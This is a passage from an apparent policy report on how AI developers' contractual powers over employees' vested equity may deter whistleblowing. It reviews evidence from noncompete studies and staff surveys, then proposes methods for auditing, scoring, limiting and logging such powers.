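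Dyck and colleagues also found that money can encourage people to speak. Health care whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers from a fraud, and employees revealed 41 per cent of the health care cases, compared with 14 per cent of cases elsewhere. The researchers did not measure what a company could do to a whistleblower's vested equity.

A more recent study, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), looked at cases from several industries. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report were each an obstacle in 40 to 80 per cent of cases. Four whistleblowers received death threats. Because all 30 eventually spoke, the study cannot show how many other people stayed silent.

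### Clauses that work even if no court would enforce them

Noncompete agreements are probably the closest parallel to an unused power over equity, because some US states refuse to enforce them. Any effect they have on workers in those states comes from the workers' beliefs rather than from court enforcement.

Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used nationally representative data on 11,500 people in the US labour force. In Senate testimony about the same data, Starr estimated that about one private-sector worker in five had a noncompete in 2014. Workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and were more likely to avoid competitors when they did move, whether or not their state enforced the agreements. Even where noncompetes were unenforceable, workers frequently gave them as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer.

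Workers with noncompetes may differ from other workers in ways that the survey missed, so this does not prove that the agreements caused the difference. But later work on beliefs makes that explanation more plausible. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to think noncompetes, including their own, are enforceable even when they clearly are not. According to Jotwell, about 75 per cent of employees in states that enforce noncompetes believed that their state did so, and about 70 per cent of those in states that do not enforce them wrongly believed the same. The law therefore made little difference to what people believed. Employees who wrongly believed that noncompetes were enforceable put less effort into looking for new jobs.

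An engineer with vested units could easily make the same mistake. A California court might well stop a company from taking the engineer's shares for $0, but the engineer may not know this or want to pay a lawyer to find out. A company's promise not to use the power may also fail to reassure people who still see the old clause in their contract.

The parallel has limits. A noncompete specifies what workers must not do, while a clause that lets the manager choose who can take part in a tender offer may not mention criticism. Some staff will never have read the clause, and it cannot deter people who do not know about it. CNBC reported that fears among OpenAI's current and former staff grew in the weeks after the press revealed the company's power to take back vested equity. Those press reports also made more people aware of what else the company could do.

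These studies of noncompetes support the limited claim that a written threat can change what people do even if the employer could not enforce it. They do not measure ordinary share ownership or employees' fear of a company's discretion over their equity.

### Surveys of AI company staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders with concerns, ran the best-known survey of staff at the leading AI developers. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in 2025 in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI sent a separate anonymous link to its contacts at each company and later opened the survey more widely.

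Some 55 per cent of respondents did not know about the internal whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. More than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether a risk was serious, and none was confident that the government would understand or act on a report.

These results suggest several reasons for silence besides equity. A researcher who is unsure whether a problem is real, does not know whom to tell and expects regulators to ignore them may stay quiet even if their shares are safe. The respondents chose to take part, so people interested in whistleblowing may have been more likely to answer.

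One respondent came closer to describing an unused power. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, quote an AI employee who expected using official reporting channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Leaving someone out of a tender offer would fit that description, but so would giving them a poor performance review or moving them to a dull project. Another employee thought going to the government would have breached their confidentiality agreements.

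An October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency asked about equity more directly. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of the AI workers surveyed said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42 per cent) and fear of "losing equity or vesting" (40 per cent). If the 40 per cent is a share of everyone who had stayed silent, about a third of all respondents were worried about equity.

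The survey answer combines fear of losing vested equity with fear of being dismissed and losing the rest, so it is weaker support than it appears for the idea that equity silences people. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* makes a similar point about OpenAI, where most staff are employed at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them. A rule that protected only vested equity would leave the fear of dismissal in place. The survey also asked about internal meetings, not public criticism, and covered "AI workers" in general, so its percentages may not apply to staff at the leading developers.

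Staff at Google DeepMind are a useful comparison because Google's parent company is listed and its shares trade every day. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that legally binding confidentiality rules frustrate staff at the London laboratory. Their complaint shows that a developer can restrict what its staff say without controlling when they sell shares. Confidentiality rules may also explain why staff at a private developer stay silent.

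No published study or survey has yet isolated the effect of a company's discretion over vested equity. AIWI is running a newer survey with Coventry University on barriers to speaking up and plans to publish a report. The survey covers private companies as well as listed ones such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. If it had separate questions about vested equity, unvested equity and the share price, researchers could compare people who need permission to sell with people who do not.

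### People who spoke anyway

The best evidence that equity does not silence everyone is Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers in 2024. He believed that refusing would almost certainly lose him about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The holder in the calculation faced a 5 per cent chance of losing about 92 per cent of their wealth. Under logarithmic utility, the loss Kokotajlo expected is about 15 times as bad as the holder's risk, so he must have valued his freedom to speak very highly.

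Kokotajlo's refusal shows that the threat could fail, but it is much weaker evidence of how the threat affected other people. Someone who cared a fifth as much about speaking as he did might have ignored a 5 per cent risk of loss but signed if the loss was certain. A person with children to support or a visa tied to their job might also have signed. Kokotajlo became famous partly because so few people were known to have refused.

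Other former staff have criticised OpenAI since then. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to give their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Their brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Less than two weeks later, according to Fortune, former staff including Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry signed an open letter to state officials opposing OpenAI's planned restructuring. Any signatory who still held units may have stood to gain from the restructuring, but neither interest in a higher price nor fear of exclusion from the next sale stopped them from signing.

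The public criticism is evidence against the view that control over equity makes criticism impossible. It is weaker evidence of how strong the deterrent was in earlier years, because these critics spoke after OpenAI's promises of May 2024. Some may also have sold enough equity in December 2024 to feel secure. Nobody knows how many others considered signing. Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the core work to see the most serious problems. A dozen public critics could be nearly everyone with a serious complaint or a small fraction of them.

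Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, spoke out without any equity at stake. He tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and took his concerns about the testing to the company's board, after which OpenAI dropped him from the programme. He said his position was relatively easy because his income did not depend on OpenAI and he did not have "a bunch of equity". His account fits the calculation better than the idea that equity makes no difference, though he was only guessing how he would have felt with millions of dollars at stake.

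The signatures on the Right to Warn letter of June 2024 are also consistent with deterrence. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) counted one current Google DeepMind employee among the signatories, and that person signed by name. The DeepMind employee could sell shares without asking a board, which may have made it easier to sign openly. But the letter followed weeks of bad publicity about OpenAI, so OpenAI's staff had more reason to fear for their jobs than the DeepMind employee did, and a comparison of five people can't separate that fear from worry about equity.

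The timing also suggests that OpenAI's harshest exit terms had deterred criticism, since the letter appeared on 4 June, twelve days after the company dropped them. However, the organisers may have begun work on the letter before the policy changed, and the press coverage that forced the change would also have encouraged people to speak. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit terms before any of this happened, so he at least did not need OpenAI's promise in order to speak.

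## How an auditor finds the discretion outside the employment contract

The main powers over equity at both OpenAI and SpaceX were in documents other than the employment contracts, which are the natural place to start when checking whether an AI developer could punish critics.

OpenAI's staff worked for OpenAI OpCo, LLC or its affiliates but held their units in a different company, Aestas Management Company. The operating agreement of Aestas, LLC applied to them through that company, and OpenAI GP signed it as the members' attorney-in-fact. An auditor who collected every document an employee had personally signed could still have missed the agreement that let OpenAI cancel the employee's vested units.

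At SpaceX, a short grant notice incorporates the option agreement and the whole equity plan by reference, so a holder who accepts the notice accepts all three. Clicking "accept" on the equity platform Shareworks counts as signing. The plan treats anything posted on the company's intranet as a "written" document, so a page that former staff can no longer open may still bind them. Tender offer documents are even harder to find, because they do not exist until the company organises a sale.

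### Following one grant

The most reliable way to find these documents is to start with one holder's grant and follow every reference in it. The notice for a standard SpaceX option leads to at least ten other documents:

- The notice attaches the option agreement, the plan and an exercise form, and it preserves two earlier contracts, the confidentiality agreement and the employment agreement.
- The plan refers to a separate arbitration agreement and to the company's certificate of formation, which defines the classes of shares.
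- The option agreement refers to transfer restrictions in the bylaws and to a voting proxy that the holder may have to sign when exercising the option. It also binds the holder to rules that the company adopts later.
- The board's record of the grant can override the holder's own copy. If a clerical error makes the two differ on the price, the vesting schedule or the number of shares, the board's version prevails.

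The employment agreement is on this list because any definition of Cause in it replaces the one in the equity plan. Two engineers with identical options could therefore lose them for different conduct.

None of these references leads to the tender ban that TechCrunch reported in 2024, so an auditor has to ask about share sales separately. The full procedure could run as follows:

1. Choose one current and one former holder under each equity plan, including plans that the company has replaced. When SpaceX adopted its 2024 plan, awards covering about 45 million shares were still outstanding under its 2015 plan and mostly kept the old terms.
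2. Start with one holder's grant. List every document, defined term and company that it mentions, get each document, and repeat until nothing new appears.
3. Draw a chart of the companies involved. Mark which one employs the holder, which one issued the equity, which one manages the issuer, and who signs for each.
4. Put every amendment in date order, to establish which terms applied when the holder joined, left and tried to sell.
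5. Ask for the papers from every past share sale, including sales that the company arranged privately with a few people.
6. Search all the documents for powers over vested equity, then score each power on the same sheet.
7. Compare the documents with records of what happened to people's equity.
8. List every reference that led nowhere, and publish the list with the findings.

### What to request

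An auditor should ask for each kind of document by name, because a company could truthfully answer a request for "all equity agreements" without handing over minutes, invitation lists or exit letters.

| Document | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Equity plans, current and replaced | Definitions of cause and fair market value; who settles disputes |
| Operating agreements, charters and bylaws, with all amendments | Powers to remove owners, redeem equity and refuse transfers |
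| Grant forms and the board's record of each grant | Extra conditions; differences from the holder's copy |
| Tender papers for every sale | Caps, dates, priorities and conditions for sellers |
| Eligibility rules and invitation lists, including drafts | People who met the rules but received no invitation |
| Exit letters and releases | Deadlines, promises of silence and threats to vested equity |
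| Board and committee minutes | Reasons recorded when the company made a decision |
| Delegations of authority | Which person can use a power that belongs to "the Company" |
| Valuation reports | The gap between a buyout price and the latest tender price |
| Side letters | Better or worse terms for particular people |

An auditor can easily overlook side letters. The Aestas agreement let the company, in its sole and absolute discretion, agree on a different vesting schedule with any member, so the standard schedule did not necessarily apply to everyone.

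The person or body named in a clause may not be the one that decides, because the power may have been delegated. SpaceX's board can delegate its powers to a committee, which can delegate them to a subcommittee. But the board cannot let an officer set fair market value, so if an auditor finds that the finance chief alone chose a buyout price, that is a breach of the plan.

The auditor should also ask for the equity team's file on each departure. Under SpaceX's plan, a finding of Cause for equity purposes has no effect on any other decision about the holder's rights. The personnel file could therefore record an ordinary dismissal while the equity file records a termination for Cause.

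### Which words to search for

An auditor who searched for "discretion" would find OpenAI's cancellation clause, section 7.5(d), but miss its tender clause, section 7.9, which says the manager "shall determine" who may take part. The same search would miss SpaceX's section 2(e), which makes the board's decisions final. A search for "forfeit" would miss OpenAI's section 7.5(d), which describes units as "cancelled and reduced to zero".

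A better search uses several terms for each kind of power:

- **Discretion:** "discretion", "determine", "good faith", "consent", "approve", "acceptable to", "final and binding".
- **Cause:** "cause", "misconduct", "dishonesty", "materially adverse", "violation".
- **Redemption and cancellation:** "redeem", "repurchase", "reacquire", "cancel", "forfeit", "reduced to zero", "no payment".
- **Eligibility:** "eligible", "participate", "tender", "secondary sale".
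- **Compliance with policy:** "policy", "rules and regulations", "from time to time", "as amended".

Capital letters can also matter, because they usually mean that the contract defines a term. Section 6.14(g) of the Aestas agreement lets the company make a decision in its "Sole Discretion", but the definition is not in the public pages. It might have released the company from considering a member's interests at all, or it might have set some limit. Sections 7.5(d) and 7.8(g) use "sole and absolute discretion" in lower case, so it is unclear whether the definition covered them.

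No list of search terms will catch every relevant clause, and text recognition often garbles scanned contracts, so the auditor should also read the sections on transfers, departures and administration in full.

### Scoring each power

An auditor can use eight questions to compare clauses from different companies, scoring each answer from 0, if the text protects the holder well, to 2, if it leaves the matter to the company.

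| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power? | An event that outsiders can check | A vague event | Nothing in particular |
| Who decides? | Someone outside the company | The board or its committee | Management, or "the Company" |
| By what standard? | Reasonableness or another objective test | Good faith | Sole discretion, or none stated |
| At what price? | An independent valuation or recent market price | The company's own valuation | Nothing, or whatever the company chooses |
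| With what notice? | A warning and time to respond | A warning only | None |
| Is there an appeal? | Yes, to someone independent | The text is silent | The text restricts or rules out review |
| Does it reach former staff? | No | Partly, or the text is disputable | Yes |
| Can a later policy change it? | No | Only with the holder's consent | Yes, by the company alone |

If a missing document could change the answer to a question, the auditor should mark that question "unknown" and leave it out of the total. A score of 0 would reward the company for withholding the document, and a score of 2 would assume the worst without evidence.

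| Question | OpenAI 7.5(d), cancellation | OpenAI 7.9, tender offers | SpaceX 2(e), final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 1: removal on one of three grounds, one of them vague | 2: none | 2: any decision under the plan |
| Decision-maker | 2: "the Company" | 2: the manager | 1: the board or its committee |
| Standard | 2: sole and absolute discretion | 2: none stated | 1: good faith |
| Price | 2: nothing | 2: the manager sets it | 1: protects the board's own valuation |
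| Notice | 2: none | 2: none | 2: none |
| Appeal | 1: public pages are silent | 1: public pages are silent | 2: rules out review "by any person" |
| Former staff | 1: disputable if they have already left | 2: yes | 2: binds "all persons" |
| Later policy | Unknown | 2: sellers had to follow company policies | 2: the board can adopt new rules |
| Total | 11 out of 14 | 15 out of 16 | 13 out of 16 |

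The tender clause scores worse than the cancellation clause, even though an excluded holder keeps every unit, because the total measures how freely the company can act, not how much the holder can lose. An auditor should therefore record the largest possible loss beside each score. If someone holds 1,000 vested units worth $480,000, the company could take the full amount under section 7.5(d), while under section 7.9 it could stop the holder from selling for as long as the manager wished. The questions are weighted equally only for simplicity, and a reader who cares most about appeals could reasonably weight them differently.

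Section 2(e) only protects other decisions from challenge, so the auditor should note it beside each power it covers. It covers decisions by the board, but under the plan "the Company" decides whether a termination was for Cause. If a personnel manager made that finding and the board never considered it, the holder could argue that 2(e) does not protect it. The delegations of authority would show who had the power to decide.

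SpaceX's option agreement makes all the board's determinations final and does not repeat the plan's condition that the board must act in good faith. The plan prevails if the two conflict, so the condition probably still applies, but a holder who read only the option agreement would not know about it.

The auditor should record promises made outside the contract on a separate line, noting the date of each, whom it covers and whether the company has amended the contract to match. OpenAI's promises in 2024 not to cancel vested units and to let former staff sell on equal terms make these clauses less threatening in practice, but they do not change the scores of the 2023 text.

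### Checking the documents against other records

The ownership ledger, which lists who holds what, can show whether a company has used its powers. Suppose staff hold 10 million vested units at the start of a year, another 2 million vest, and the company buys 1.5 million in a tender offer. With no other changes, staff should hold 10.5 million at the end. If the ledger shows 10.48 million, the auditor needs an explanation for the missing 20,000. A few holders may have given units to charity, or the company may have cancelled one person's stake.

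This check cannot find someone the company left out of a sale, because a holder's unit count stays the same whether they were excluded or were invited and chose not to sell. The auditor has to apply the eligibility rules to the ledger and compare the result with the invitation list. If 700 people meet the rules and the company invited 688, it should be able to explain the other 12. The auditor has to test separately whether those 12 include an unusual number of critics.

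People outside the company hold some of the records. SpaceX can send "stop transfer" instructions to its transfer agent, the firm that keeps the share register, and those instructions would show when the company blocked a holder from transferring shares. Before its listing, SpaceX had to send repurchase notices by registered or certified mail, which leaves a dated record.

Financial statements are less precise. US accounting rules require companies to disclose how many options staff exercised, forfeited or let expire during the year. The "forfeited" figure mostly counts unvested awards, and it would not include a share taken back for $0, because that option was already recorded as exercised. The statement of changes in equity may include the share, but large companies report such movements in thousands or millions, so rounding could hide a repurchase of 1,000 shares. The notes are more useful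 for learning that a tender took place and how much the company spent on it.

A stock market listing can make the contracts themselves public, as SpaceX's did. But a standard award form leaves the holder's name, price and vesting schedule blank, so an auditor can't tell from it whether an executive negotiated better terms.

### What stays hidden

Even a cooperative company will usually withhold legal advice, which the law protects as privileged. That could include the most revealing evidence, such as an email asking a lawyer whether the company may exclude a particular critic. The auditor can ask for a log of the withheld documents, with dates, authors and recipients. A burst of legal advice about one holder in the week before a tender would not prove retaliation, but the auditor would have reason to ask more about that holder.

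Companies can also make decisions orally. An executive might phone the equity team and ask it to drop a name from a list. An auditor who compared successive drafts of the list would see the change but not the reason for it.

Some gaps are due to missing pages. Besides the definitions and section 10.29, the public copy of the Aestas agreement lacks Schedule A, which gave the issue date of each member's interest.

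Interviews with equity holders can help, but they can put the holders at risk. A holder who shows an auditor confidential papers may breach a release like OpenAI's, or give a company like SpaceX grounds to find Cause. An auditor should first get the company's written permission for all current and former staff to share their equity papers, rather than only named people, so that the company does not learn who has spoken.

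### Whether existing assessments look at equity

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers on 37 indicators, three of which concern whistleblowing. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scores the quality of a whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points, none of which is about equity. OpenAI scored 10 for its list of forbidden kinds of retaliation, and that score doesn't depend on whether its current plan contains a clause like 7.9.

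The institute's survey of companies has the same gap. One question covers clauses that could deter staff from disclosing AI risks, but only those in "employment-, separation-, or settlement-related agreements". A company with a harsh equity plan could truthfully answer that it has no such clauses. Only one of the possible answers mentions equity, and it is for companies that have these clauses but promise in writing not to enforce them by withholding pay or equity.

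OpenAI answered that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but not reports to regulators. It also said it had no non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements with particular people, so the exception it made for such agreements in 2024 still seems to apply.

Another question covers the kinds of retaliation a company's policy forbids. The options include lower compensation and exclusion from meetings, but not exclusion from a share sale. The index mentions OpenAI's "equity-clawback clauses" in its review of each company's record. But its guidance gives double weight to evidence from the past 24 months, and the events of May 2024 were just too old to qualify for the extra weight by the cut-off date of 3 June 2026.

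Every company scored zero on monitoring whistleblowers for signs of retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. Such monitoring would be well suited to detecting retaliation through equity, because at the pace of OpenAI's recent share sales, a 12-month period would normally include one. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, so even if it asked directly about equity, it would get only the company's own account.

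Outside auditors could do better with access to internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check leading developers' safety and security claims, at one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely largely on the company's written statements, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff. At the second, they also see records of governance decisions and interview people across several departments. The lists of typical access for these two levels do not name equity plans or tender offer documents, although board minutes about a share sale could count as governance records.

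Retaliation against staff is not a main subject of the proposal, which focuses on misuse of AI, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. But its method gives auditors a good reason to ask about equity. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor needs to know what incentives people faced when they wrote a company's documents. The same applies to the people an auditor interviews. Before relying on an engineer's assurance that safety testing went well, the auditor should know whether the company can keep that engineer out of the next share sale.

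They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined and wrong about the company as a whole. An auditor who correctly reports that a developer's employment contracts contain no threat to vested equity could make this mistake.

### What METR's reviews show about access

METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. Those reviews cover topics such as AI sabotage and automated research, which have little to do with staff equity, but they show how much an outside reviewer can get from a cooperative developer.

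When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, it received redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained further confidential evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic again supplied an unredacted version and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). An equity auditor could likewise ask for the complete contracts, a proposed public version, and answers to follow-up questions.

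An auditor has to build the list of documents independently, because a developer could hand over an unredacted equity plan and never mention its tender papers. A risk report can have similar omissions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, yet the report under review relied heavily on evidence that was not public. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with the company, and did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate. In its May review of the same section, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

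Readers also need to know whether the withheld material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. An equity auditor could publish a similar statement about withheld clauses, though it would sometimes have to say that those clauses were important. When METR assessed in October 2026 how fast AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

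A short deadline can limit an auditor as much as secrecy can. OpenAI gave the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face incident, and critics complained that this was too short, according to Nolan. Six days might be enough to read one equity plan, but it is hardly enough to trace grants through several companies and compare invitation lists from years of share sales.

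Developers have less reason to keep equity terms secret than to protect research results. An auditor can redact holders' names and the size of their stakes, which are private, without hiding the rules. SpaceX published its plan and award forms when it went public, and a rival would learn little about rockets or AI models from the definition of Cause.

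## Ways to limit the discretion and to monitor its use

A company that agrees to give up a power over staff equity can announce the change, write it into a policy, amend the document that grants the power, or make a promise that each holder can enforce. Legislators can also take the power away. These limits differ mainly in who can enforce them and how easily the company can reverse them.

### Five limits, from weakest to strongest

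A public statement is the weakest limit. Holders usually can't enforce it unless they relied on it, and they may sign it away. SpaceX's option grant notice supersedes all earlier "promises and/or representations" about the option, so a holder who accepts a notice like that could lose the benefit of a promise the chief executive made a month earlier. A company that breaks a public promise risks embarrassment, but it may avoid this if it quietly leaves only one person out of a sale.

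An internal policy is slightly better, because the people who run share sales will normally follow it. But the company can rewrite it, and former staff may not be able to see the current version. SpaceX's board, for example, can adopt, amend and revoke the rules for running its equity plan. In the letter that Senator Schatz's office published in July 2024, five senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether it followed those practices itself.

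An amendment removes the power from the contract, so holders no longer have to trust the company not to use it. But the company may be able to restore it. OpenAI GP could sign for the members of Aestas, and SpaceX's board can change an award without the holder's consent if it decides that the change does no material harm.

A covenant, meaning a binding promise in the contract, is stronger if the company can't change it without the consent of each affected holder. It should also bind any company that takes over the business and give former staff an express right to enforce it. SpaceX's award agreements already bind any successor to the company's obligations, and they let the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares in a listing) enforce the lock-up against staff. The agreements could also have let former employees enforce a promise of equal treatment.

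A statute is the hardest limit for a company to escape because it applies without the company's consent. But existing American laws mostly protect reports made to the government or within the company. A modest covenant that covered articles and interviews could therefore protect a public critic better than a stronger law that left them out.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
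| Public statement | Usually only a holder who relied on it | The company, at any time |
| Internal policy | Mostly the company itself | The company, at any time |
| Amended document | Holders, under the contract | Whoever has the power to amend the document |
| Covenant | Each holder it covers, including former staff | The company, with that holder's consent |
| Statute | Regulators, holders or both, depending on the law | Legislators |

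### Whether OpenAI's 2024 promises bind it

OpenAI made its promises about cancellation, forced redemption and equal access in a memo and in a document on its equity administration software. These promises fall between a public statement and an internal policy in form. Because OpenAI addressed them directly to equity holders, the holders can more easily argue that they relied on the promises.

The promise about redemption may have become stronger since. CNBC reported that OpenAI said it would revise its equity documents to match the promise. In July 2024, OpenAI told the senators that it had updated its documents. If it deleted section 7.8(g), it can no longer misuse the power that section gave it. But no amended operating agreement is public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI deleted the clause, narrowed it or changed only its exit papers.

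The holder with the best claim would be someone who resigned in June 2024 and, trusting the memo, let the 60-day deadline pass without signing a release. Under the 2023 agreement, that person would have lost their units automatically. If OpenAI later tried to use the old deadline, a court might well enforce the memo under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that enforces a promise when someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. The promise of equal access is harder to enforce this way, because most former employees probably didn't act any differently in response to it.

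The wording also leaves gaps. OpenAI promised the same limit to "all sellers", which does not help anyone it bars from selling. The June document did not mention donation rounds, which OpenAI had earlier told staff it would probably offer "to active employees only". Section 7.8(g) let the company redeem the units itself or arrange a forced sale to someone else, but the promise mentioned only redemption. A fair reader would probably treat both as the same provision, but it would have been more careful to name both.

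None of the promises has an end date or a procedure for withdrawal. OpenAI could probably withdraw equal access before a future sale by telling holders in advance. It would have much more trouble reversing the promise about cancellation for someone who had already relied on it.

The October 2025 recapitalisation makes these promises less certain. The May memo covers "vested units", so if holders now own ordinary shares, OpenAI could argue that the memo no longer applies. The redemption promise is safer because it covers any such provision in "employee equity documents", a phrase wide enough to include a new stock plan. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI repeated either promise in the documents that now govern staff equity.

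California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have made the promises easier to enforce. He secured concessions from OpenAI before agreeing not to oppose the recapitalisation in court. According to his statement to Fortune (2025), these covered charitable assets, safety and keeping the company in California. None was about staff equity, although staying in California may help equity holders indirectly, because state law gives extra protection to people who live and work there.

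As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has acted in line with its promises. Former staff took part in the sales of October 2025 and August 2026. More than 75 people each sold the maximum of $30 million in the October sale, according to HODL FM's account of a Wall Street Journal report. The published figures don't separate current from former employees, so they don't show whether any former employees got this higher cap.

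People who relied on OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity can probably hold the company to it. The promise of equal access to tender offers matters most to a critic who wants to sell, but it is the easiest for OpenAI to withdraw.

### Drafting remedies and what they cost

The surest remedy is to delete every power over vested equity. SpaceX has already given up one of these powers, since its repurchase right ended when it listed. A private company would lose more by doing the same, because it might need buybacks to keep its list of owners short. It could narrow its powers instead:

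| Remedy | What the document would provide | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list for Cause | A few serious acts, such as fraud or theft of trade secrets, with no general ground such as breach of "any Company policy" | Some people who behave badly keep their equity |
| Objective tender eligibility | Everyone with vested equity and a set length of service can sell on the same terms | Less control over who benefits from a sale |
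| Repurchase at the latest tender price | The company pays what buyers last paid, not the tax valuation | More expensive buybacks |
| Bar on punishing speech | No use of equity powers because of a protected report or a statement about risk | Disputes about motive |
| Written reasons | The holder receives a dated reason, and the approver's name, before the sale opens | Paperwork that a holder could use in a lawsuit |
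| Independent review | Independent directors or an arbitrator can reverse the decision | Fees and delay |

Equal terms would cost current staff money when holders offer more stock than investors will buy. Suppose investors want $1.6 billion of stock, current staff offer $1.5 billion and former staff offer $0.5 billion. If current staff have priority, they sell everything and former staff sell only $0.1 billion. An equal cutback lets everyone sell 80 per cent of what they offered, which moves $0.3 billion from current to former staff. A company that runs sales to keep people from leaving may not want that. It could keep the priority and still protect critics by making it a fixed rule that nobody can alter for one person.

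If a company buys back 100,000 shares a year at a tax valuation of $60 when the latest tender price is $100, paying the tender price would be fairer and would cost another $4 million a year. Even that price may be out of date, so the contract could require the company to pay the former holder the difference if it held a sale at a higher price within 12 months of the buyback. Such a clause would probably have saved Joseph Nemec, the retired Booz Allen partner, most of the $41 million he lost.

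The ban on punishing speech needs the most careful drafting. It should cover warnings about lawful but dangerous activity, which many whistleblower laws leave out. It should also bind every company that has power over the equity. The senators asked OpenAI to remove harmful provisions "from employment agreements", but its main powers over staff equity were in another company's operating agreement.

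An employee who expects to be excluded from a share sale for a legitimate reason might publish criticism first and then claim retaliation. The company could protect itself by recording its reason before the criticism appears. Equity holders face a harder problem, because California's 90-day presumption of retaliation may expire before the next sale. A covenant could apply a similar presumption until the next two sales have closed.

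Independent review helps only if the reviewer can reverse the decision. Adding an arbitrator to a plan like SpaceX's would achieve little unless the company also deleted the bar on reviewing the board's good-faith decisions. Review by independent directors would be quicker and cheaper, but they may own shares or depend on the chief executive for their seats. Anthropic has an unusual advantage because a trust can elect most of its directors, and the company describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors.

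Because a review may take longer than the sale, the company can let the sale go ahead and reserve enough of it for people who have appealed. Sellers in OpenAI's October 2025 sale sold an average of about $11 million each, so nine appeals would have required a reserve of about $99 million, or 1.5 per cent of the total.

### Fraud, leaks and competitors

Companies may object that they need wide discretion because they can't predict every kind of misconduct, and that suing is too slow. Speed matters when someone who has stolen from the company is about to sell their shares, but the company can freeze the shares without cancelling them. If an employee with $6 million in vested shares appears to have stolen $1 million, the company could hold back $1 million plus likely legal costs until an arbitrator decides, so it doesn't need the power to take all $6 million.

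The closed list can cover serious leaks by including theft of trade secrets. An arbitrator would then decide whether an article revealed a secret or merely embarrassed the company. Lesser breaches of confidence could still lead to dismissal or a claim for damages.

A company worried about competitors can restrict who reads the sale documents instead of who can sell, as Rippling could have done. OpenAI dropped its harsher terms for competitors' staff in June 2024 and still completed three sales as its valuation rose to $852 billion, although that does not prove the old terms were useless.

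A closed list will still miss some cases. A company might have good evidence that an employee was working for a foreign intelligence service but be unable to show it to an arbitrator in time. The contract could allow an emergency suspension of up to 60 days, which independent directors would have to confirm within a week. A company could abuse that power to keep a critic out of one sale, so the contract should require the company to buy the employee's equity at the sale price if the suspicion turns out to be unfounded.

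### A log of every decision

Limits on paper don't show how a company treats people. To find out, an outside reviewer needs a log of every exclusion, repurchase, cutback and waiver. An invented extract shows what it might contain:

| Date | Holder | Decision | Value | Reason | Proposed by | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 417 | Exclusion | $4 million | Under two years' service | Equity team | Finance chief |
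| 2 March | 122 | Waiver of the service rule | $3 million | Retention | Chief executive | Finance chief |
| 9 March | 388 | Cutback of 50 per cent | $2 million | Too much stock on offer | Equity team | Board committee |
| 30 April | 205 | Repurchase | $1 million | Left the company | General counsel | Board committee |

The company excluded holder 417 under a rule that it waived for holder 122. If the log left out waivers, the exclusion would look routine. There may be a good explanation for the difference, but if holder 417 had recently criticised the company, the reviewer should ask for it. The reviewer should also check whether everyone in the same position as holder 388 had the same cutback, and whether the company repurchased shares from other people who left when holder 205 did.

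The company should send each entry to the reviewer on the day of the decision. Otherwise it could write the reasons after someone complains. The reviewer also needs the draft invitation list before a sale opens, because some company-run sales may now last only 10 business days.

The reviewer then compares the log with a list of critics. Public critics are easy to identify, but the company may not know who has reported a concern confidentially, and the check must not reveal their identities. Whoever runs the confidential reporting channel could give those names directly to the reviewer, who would never share the combined list with the company.

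The reviewer's questions can also expose a confidential reporter. If the reviewer asks only why the company excluded holder 417, the company may guess that 417 reported something. The reviewer should therefore ask for the evidence behind every exclusion after every sale, whether or not anyone has complained. Any published total should combine public critics and confidential reporters, because a separate figure for one or two reporters could identify them.

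### How many excluded critics chance would explain

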